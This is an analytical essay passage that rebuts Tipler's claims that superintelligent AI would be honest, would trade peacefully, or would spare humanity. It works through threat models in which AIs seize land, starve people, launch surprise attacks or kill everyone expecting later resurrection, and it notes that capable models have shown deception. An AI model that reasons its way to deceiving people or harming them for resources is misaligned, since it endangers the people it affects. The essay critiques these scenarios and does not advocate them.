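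Human partners might notice errors that an AI's copies miss, because their minds have a very different history. Copies of one program would probably share the same blind spots, and an error can last a long time when everyone is biased in the same direction, as happened with Millikan's number. But an AI could get much of this benefit by building other AIs to different designs. If it did want human checkers, it might need only a few thousand, and it would have no reason to give them good lives beyond what kept them useful. Our checking would also become less useful as the gap between the machines' abilities and ours grew.

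Tipler damages his argument even more by conceding that human brains contain this ethics whether or not we want to use it "in all circumstances", and that when we don't use it we produce cargo cult science. He more or less has to say this, since people lie and kill. A commenter in the thread with the username Incorrect thinks Tipler's only possible reply is to call some humans irrational, and adds, "Better hope that nobody builds an 'irrational' AI." The concession gives Tipler another reply, that killers have the ethics but ignore it. But then an AI could also have it and ignore it, so the ethics wouldn't protect anyone. If containing the ethics instead means always obeying it, then humans don't contain it, and human-level intelligence is possible without it.

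The threat of cargo cult science doesn't close this gap, because dishonesty leads to bad science when it is about the research itself. A person can be scrupulous in the laboratory and still lie to the police about what happened to a neighbour, without harming the research. The final claim, that AIs could not destroy humanity even if they wished to, is therefore very hard to defend. An AI with that wish would presumably have plans and weapons, and it would lose honest conversation only after it had succeeded.

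The philosopher Alan Gewirth, whom Armstrong mentions, gave a more careful argument for something like Tipler's conclusion. He argued in 1978 that all agents must respect one another's freedom and well-being. Very roughly, anyone who acts needs freedom and well-being in order to act, and so must claim a right to them. The only basis for this claim is being an agent, so consistency requires granting the same right to every other agent. If this argument worked, it would protect people directly, without an intermediate step about honesty. The doubtful step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. A machine could want to keep running, and act to make sure that it did, without thinking that anyone was obliged to let it. It would then have claimed no right that consistency required it to grant to us.

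### Science as a social practice

Tipler's best reply is to argue about communities rather than what a single mind must contain. In the Edge essay he says that science and technology depend on the "free, non-violent interchange of ideas". Feynman's speech gives this some support. Later researchers who ran rats through mazes ignored Young's discoveries and kept using the old methods. At a big accelerator, an experimenter who needed measurements on ordinary hydrogen had to use those from someone else's apparatus, because the managers wanted new results and left no time to repeat old ones. Feynman said that students picked up scientific integrity "by osmosis", if at all, and hoped his audience would be lucky enough to work somewhere that let them keep it. So honest science is fragile, and a civilisation of machines that constantly lied to each other would probably fall behind one that didn't.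 Awret similarly argues that requiring scientific honesty of advanced AIs could only improve them.

This is a good argument for expecting AIs to be honest with their colleagues about their research, but it doesn't extend to everyone their research affects. Feynman worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War, where physicists had to be honest with each other about their calculations or the atomic bomb would not have worked. They argued freely, caught one another's mistakes, and built a weapon that killed around a hundred thousand people, possibly more. A community of AIs could be just as open internally and just as dangerous to outsiders.

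The argument also depends on timing. Science takes years or decades to decay when honesty fails, and an AI that already had the technology to kill everyone would not need any further discoveries to do it.

### Honesty and capability in current AI models

If intelligence required honesty, more capable AI models should be more honest without anyone working at it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, which is a small part of honesty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and the version now in use has 3,000. To get a model's "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong, and admits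 ignorance on the other 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

Hallucination rates don't closely track capability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro performed outstandingly in other ways, but its rate was 88%, against 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%, but is not among the three models with the lowest rates. A model evidently doesn't need to be very capable to avoid guessing. Highly capable models can still do best overall, though their greater knowledge may explain much of that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the firm's combined score for knowledge and hallucination with 44 on a scale from -100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's broader index of intelligence and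 the avoidance of wrong guesses a separate weight of 5%. Separate weights make sense only because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

These rates are weak evidence about lying, because they don't show whether a model has fooled itself, in Feynman's terms, into thinking it knows the answer, or is trying to fool someone else with an answer it knows is a guess. But capable models have also shown deception in other tests, which is more direct evidence against Tipler's argument.

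Tipler claims that a human-level AI must have this ethics, so one dishonest model of sufficient intelligence would prove him wrong. He could reply that present models are not yet "true" human-level intelligences, but he would then need to say what they lack without making honesty part of the definition. Honest models can't prove his claim, however many there are. They are also poor evidence for it, because companies train their models to be honest, and the models' honesty may only show that the training worked.

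## Tipler's arguments that AI would have no reason to harm people

An AI with no built-in ethics might still leave people alone if it had nothing to gain by harming them. Tipler has argued that people would make useful trading partners, that cooperation is beneficial in the long run, and that machines will find all the room they need in space. Most recently, he has argued that AIs could bring us back to life even if they killed us.

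### Trade with superior machines

In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler writes that intelligent machines would make us better off "even if they are our superiors in every way". He relies on the theory of comparative advantage, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the gains depend on how much of one good each party gives up to produce another.

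Suppose an AI can make either 100 units of computing or 100 units of food a day, and a person can make either 1 unit of computing or 4 units of food. To make a unit of food, the AI has to give up a unit of computing, but the person gives up only a quarter of a unit. If the AI trades 2 units of computing for the person's 4 units of food, it avoids giving up 4 units of computing to make that food itself, so it gains 2. The person gets 2 units of computing instead of the 1 they could have made alone.

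Now suppose that the AI could use the person's land to make 10 more units of computing a day. It would gain 10 units a day by taking the land and lose the 2 it was making from trade. If it cares only about computing and can take the land using few resources, it will.

This doesn't refute Ricardo, whose theory compares trading with being left alone. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, that comparison makes sense only if each party is free to refuse. Horses never chose to trade with their owners, so the theory never applied to them. The theory assumes that each side respects the other's property, but the question is whether AIs would respect ours.

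In the essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans arriving in the Americas. They could have grown richer by trading peacefully with the people who lived there, but those people's labour wasn't necessarily worth more than their land. He adds that the usual arithmetic leaves out the food that workers need to stay alive. If the person in my illustration needed 3 of the 4 units of food to survive, only 1 would be left to sell, and the AI's gain from trade would fall to half a unit.

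Wages can fall too low to live on even if AIs never steal anything. In the example, any price between a quarter of a unit and one unit of computing benefits both sides, but if many people are selling food, the price will be close to the bottom of that range. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) estimates that the chance of human wages falling below what people need to survive is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. This could happen if AIs bid up the price of land, since land that grows food could hold computers instead. Barnett notes that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. But dividends are worth something only if AIs respect property, and welfare and charity depend on somebody caring about us.

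Tipler also warns that it would be unwise to enslave or murder intelligent machines, citing the monster in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which was friendly until people attacked it. The warning is decent advice, but he describes the monster as innately good, which assumes an answer to the question of whether AI would be good. The monster also took revenge on people who had never hurt it, starting with a young boy.

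Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a much stronger argument along these lines in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. Under present law an owner can delete an AI or take whatever it earns, so an AI with its own goals has little to lose by fighting. In their model, a side that attacks by surprise gets a payoff of 5,000 and its victim gets nothing, while each side gets 1,000 if both attack. If the two sides trade under enforceable contracts instead, each gets only 3 per round, but they can keep trading. After 1,667 rounds each has more than 5,000, which is more than it would have gotten from a successful surprise attack.

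This depends on both sides being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round is worth 0.1% less than the one before, trade that goes on forever is worth only 3,000 in total, and a surprise attack is worth more. Salib and Goldstein intend their numbers only as an illustration, so this doesn't refute the proposal, but an AI that was confident of winning might still prefer attacking to waiting for the gains from peace.

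They also accept that the argument fails if people have nothing to offer. Whether people do may depend on what AIs are short of. An AI that wants to discover prime numbers and is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy instead, people use up energy it needs just by staying alive, so the AI would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark".

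In the podcast interview *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) raises the problem that a superintelligence might find it harder to explain a job to a person than to do it itself. Salib agrees that this kind of difficulty can prevent trade. He also concedes that if both sides can foresee a date in the near future when trade will stop being worthwhile, each has a reason to attack now. Trade could therefore help keep the peace while AIs need us and courts can hold them to their contracts. But Tipler applies the argument to machines that surpass us in everything, and such machines may not need us or our courts.

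### Cooperation and the Rotten Kid Theorem

Later in the 1994 book, Tipler predicts that machines near the Omega Point will bring back the dead as simulations. The simulated people would have nothing to sell, and he admits that they could neither pay for immortality nor force anyone to grant it, but he still expects the machines to be kind to them.

Tipler's main reason comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. Each does better by exploiting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both exploit than if both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, though, a player who exploits the other now may lose their cooperation later. Axelrod found that a good strategy is to start by cooperating and to exploit the other player only if they have just exploited you.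 Tipler adds that being generous to everyone is advantageous when it takes few resources. Near the Omega Point, he argues, everyone will expect to deal with everyone else infinitely often, and computing power will be so plentiful that reviving humanity will take a negligible share of it.

In a mailing-list post, *Re: The Physics of Immortality*, the futurist Anders Sandberg (1998) calls this "the weak part" of Tipler's theory, though he also says that the argument "isn't that bad". The argument works best for beings of similar power. Cooperation is a good strategy in Axelrod's games because the other player can retaliate, but a simulated person can't retaliate against whoever runs the simulation. The machines would have good reason to cooperate with one another, but that gives them no reason to be kind to us, unless some of them already cared about us and would punish the rest for mistreating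 us.

Cooperation may not last even among equals. In some simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, groups of cooperators outcompete exploiters, who gain little from cheating each other. But once nearly everyone cooperates, a few exploiters can gain a lot by cheating the trusting majority, and exploitation spreads again. This cycle can repeat, so if the far future contains infinitely many rounds, it could contain infinitely many periods of exploitation.

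Even if reviving everyone takes almost no resources, that also gives us little reason to expect kindness, because a cruel being could do it as easily as a kind one and then torture us forever. Tipler writes that doing good will take only slightly more resources than doing evil, so we can count on good, "especially if the Person making the choice is basically good". His conclusion depends mostly on that last condition.

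Tipler's view of animals shows how easily kindness can exclude some beings, even when including them would take little effort. He thinks the machines will have the power to revive every cockroach and fly, but no motive to give them eternal life. Humans qualify, in his view, because a human mind with enough time and memory could solve any solvable problem, whereas a fly with more memory would only repeat itself. That may be the right place to draw the line, but the machines will decide where to draw it, and they might decide that what matters is some ability that they have and we don't.

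He also appeals to the Rotten Kid Theorem, a result in economics about families. Suppose a loving parent always splits the family's money equally between two children, who currently get $100 each. The older child hates the younger one and could make $10 by doing something that costs the younger one $30. The family would then have $180 instead of $200, so each child would get $90 and the older one would be worse off. Even a hateful child therefore has a selfish reason to behave well. Tipler uses this to suggest that the Omega Point could turn a resurrected Hitler's hatred into love.

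The theorem describes how selfish people behave when an altruist controls enough of the money, but it gives no reason to expect that whoever controls the money will be an altruist. If superintelligent machines control nearly everything, they are in the parent's position, and we need to know whether they care about us. The theorem might be more useful earlier, when people still hold most of the wealth and can cut off an AI that behaves badly, but it would stop applying once the AI could take the money for itself.

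### Room to expand

In his 2015 Edge essay, Tipler argues more simply that AIs and humans will have nothing to fight about, because humans can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe. He also thinks AIs will be peaceful by nature. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's finding that violence has declined as civilisation has advanced, and attributes the decline to science's need for a peaceful exchange of ideas. In his view, human violence is left over from our tribal past, but AIs will be "born" as individuals with a non-violent scientific attitude, because otherwise they couldn't adapt to the extreme conditions of space.

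Pinker himself attributes much of the decline in violence to governments that punish it and to trade that makes other people worth more alive than dead. Neither would restrain a superintelligence that nobody could punish and that had no use for us. Reaching space doesn't require a peaceful attitude either. The first rocket to reach space, in 1944, was a V-2, a weapon that Nazi Germany fired at London and mass-produced with slave labour. AIs also might not be individuals in the sense Tipler's argument requires. A million copies of one program could share a single goal and be more loyal to each other than the members of any tribe. Even without tribal hatred, an AI could kill people because they were in its way.

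Tipler and Bostrom both expect machines to spread through space using von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. In 1994 Tipler described a probe with a payload of 100 grams that could carry a simulated city of 10,000 people. He thought the first could leave by the middle of this century and its descendants could settle the galaxy in about 600,000 years. At their destinations, the probes would grow humans from artificial egg cells, and robot nannies would raise the children. By 2015 he had dropped this part of the plan, writing that no carbon-based human would ever cross interstellar space.

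Bostrom points out that the probes would let a machine expand using few resources, since it would need only one successful launch. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to expand, because it could use the extra resources to calculate better plans and build stronger defences. So an AI's interest in space doesn't imply that it would lose interest in Earth. Bostrom describes expansion as beginning with the home planet and spreading outward in all directions. He says human beings might be threats, but "they certainly constitute physical resources".

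Tipler compares AIs leaving Earth to humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. Some people did go back in the early twentieth century, when the British moved the Maasai off much of their land in the Rift Valley to make room for white settlers. The settlers' ancestors had left Africa tens of thousands of years earlier and spread over most of the world, but the settlers still wanted good farmland there.

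Tipler's own predictions also imply that the machines would have a use for the Earth. In the Edge essay he accepts that AIs may take other planets apart, and in the 1994 book he expects our descendants to take the Earth apart long before the Sun can destroy it. He argues that this would allow more life, because living things now use only the surface, and the rest of the planet could be made into habitats in space. He is thinking of the distant future. In 2015 he predicted that anyone still alive when the Earth was doomed would become a "human download", a mind running on a computer. But he gives no reason why machines that wanted the material would wait until then.

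The size of the universe does mean that a superintelligence would give up less by sparing us. Yudkowsky calculates that if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would lose it about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give you $77 just because he can afford to. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay reply that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. They also point to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care about us a little, which might be enough if sparing the Earth takes so little of the Sun's light.

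This is probably the best version of Tipler's argument, but it still requires the AI to care about people a little, and the size of the universe can't make it care. Another commenter notes that caring a little may not be enough. If machines were dismantling the planet, people would need special habitats with their own air and food to survive, and an AI might not value us enough to provide them. It might also care about something only loosely related to our welfare, and keep us in conditions that we would hate.

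### Killing people and bringing them back

When Horgan asked in 2024 whether AI might destroy us, Tipler said that superhuman AIs "could exterminate humanity if they wished to do so". He wasn't worried, because they would know from the laws of physics that they could resurrect us whenever they wanted. They would see killing us as "putting us on ice until they've sorted things out". He also told Horgan that if you kill someone you can resurrect, you are morally obliged to resurrect them.

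This is a big change from 2012, when Tipler claimed that AIs couldn't destroy humanity even if they wanted to. The two statements are consistent if "destroy" means destroy forever. But then the 2012 claim doesn't rule out AIs killing every person on Earth, and most readers would have thought it did.

The new argument depends on Tipler's cosmology. Without an Omega Point there may never be enough computing power to bring everyone back, and the information about who we were may be lost. Even if he is right about the Omega Point, the machines couldn't revive us whenever they liked, because he says in the 1994 book that only the Omega Point could copy a person exactly enough. He also says the universe may keep expanding for as long as 5 × 10¹⁸ years, more than 300 million times its present age. The dead wouldn't notice the wait, but the machines' successors would have to keep the promise for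 all that time. An AI that wrongly believed Tipler's cosmology would be especially dangerous, because it could kill everyone while believing that it was doing no lasting harm.

The argument also requires that the resurrected person would be you. The philosopher Antony Flew objected that a copy made after your death would be only a replica. Tipler answers that your body constantly replaces its matter and your memory keeps only part of what happens to you. He concludes that a pattern makes you the same person from day to day, and that a copy could preserve this pattern just as well. Tipler reports that Flew partly conceded at a conference in 1990, saying that if exact copies of us were going to exist, it would be reasonable to stretch the word "person" to cover them, as an English court had once stretched "ship" to cover a seaplane.

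A court can decide what to call a seaplane, but it is much less clear that a decision about words could settle whether you will wake up. Tipler also allows that the machines might make several simulations of the same person. If they made two of you, each would have an equal claim to be you, but they would be different people who could live very different lives. They can't both be identical to you, so having your pattern doesn't seem to be enough to make someone you. Some philosophers reply that survival doesn't require strict identity, and that having two such successors would be as good as ordinary survival. They may be right, but it would be risky to let someone kill you on that assumption.

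Finally, the AI has to care about its obligation. In the 1994 book, Tipler offers a selfish motive. He argues that machines will want complete knowledge in order to survive, and will revive us as part of their historical research. But research wouldn't require them to give us good lives. A historian studying the Black Death might simulate it, with real suffering, and switch the simulation off at the end.

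So Tipler has to rely on the moral motive for resurrecting us, and it is hard to see which AI would act on it. An AI that felt obliged to resurrect us billions of years later would presumably also feel obliged not to kill us. Killing us would wrong us even if the AI later brought us back, just as a man who drugs his neighbours for ten years because their houses are in his way wrongs them even if he later wakes them in perfect health. An AI that didn't care about wronging us like this would have no obvious reason to care about resurrecting us.
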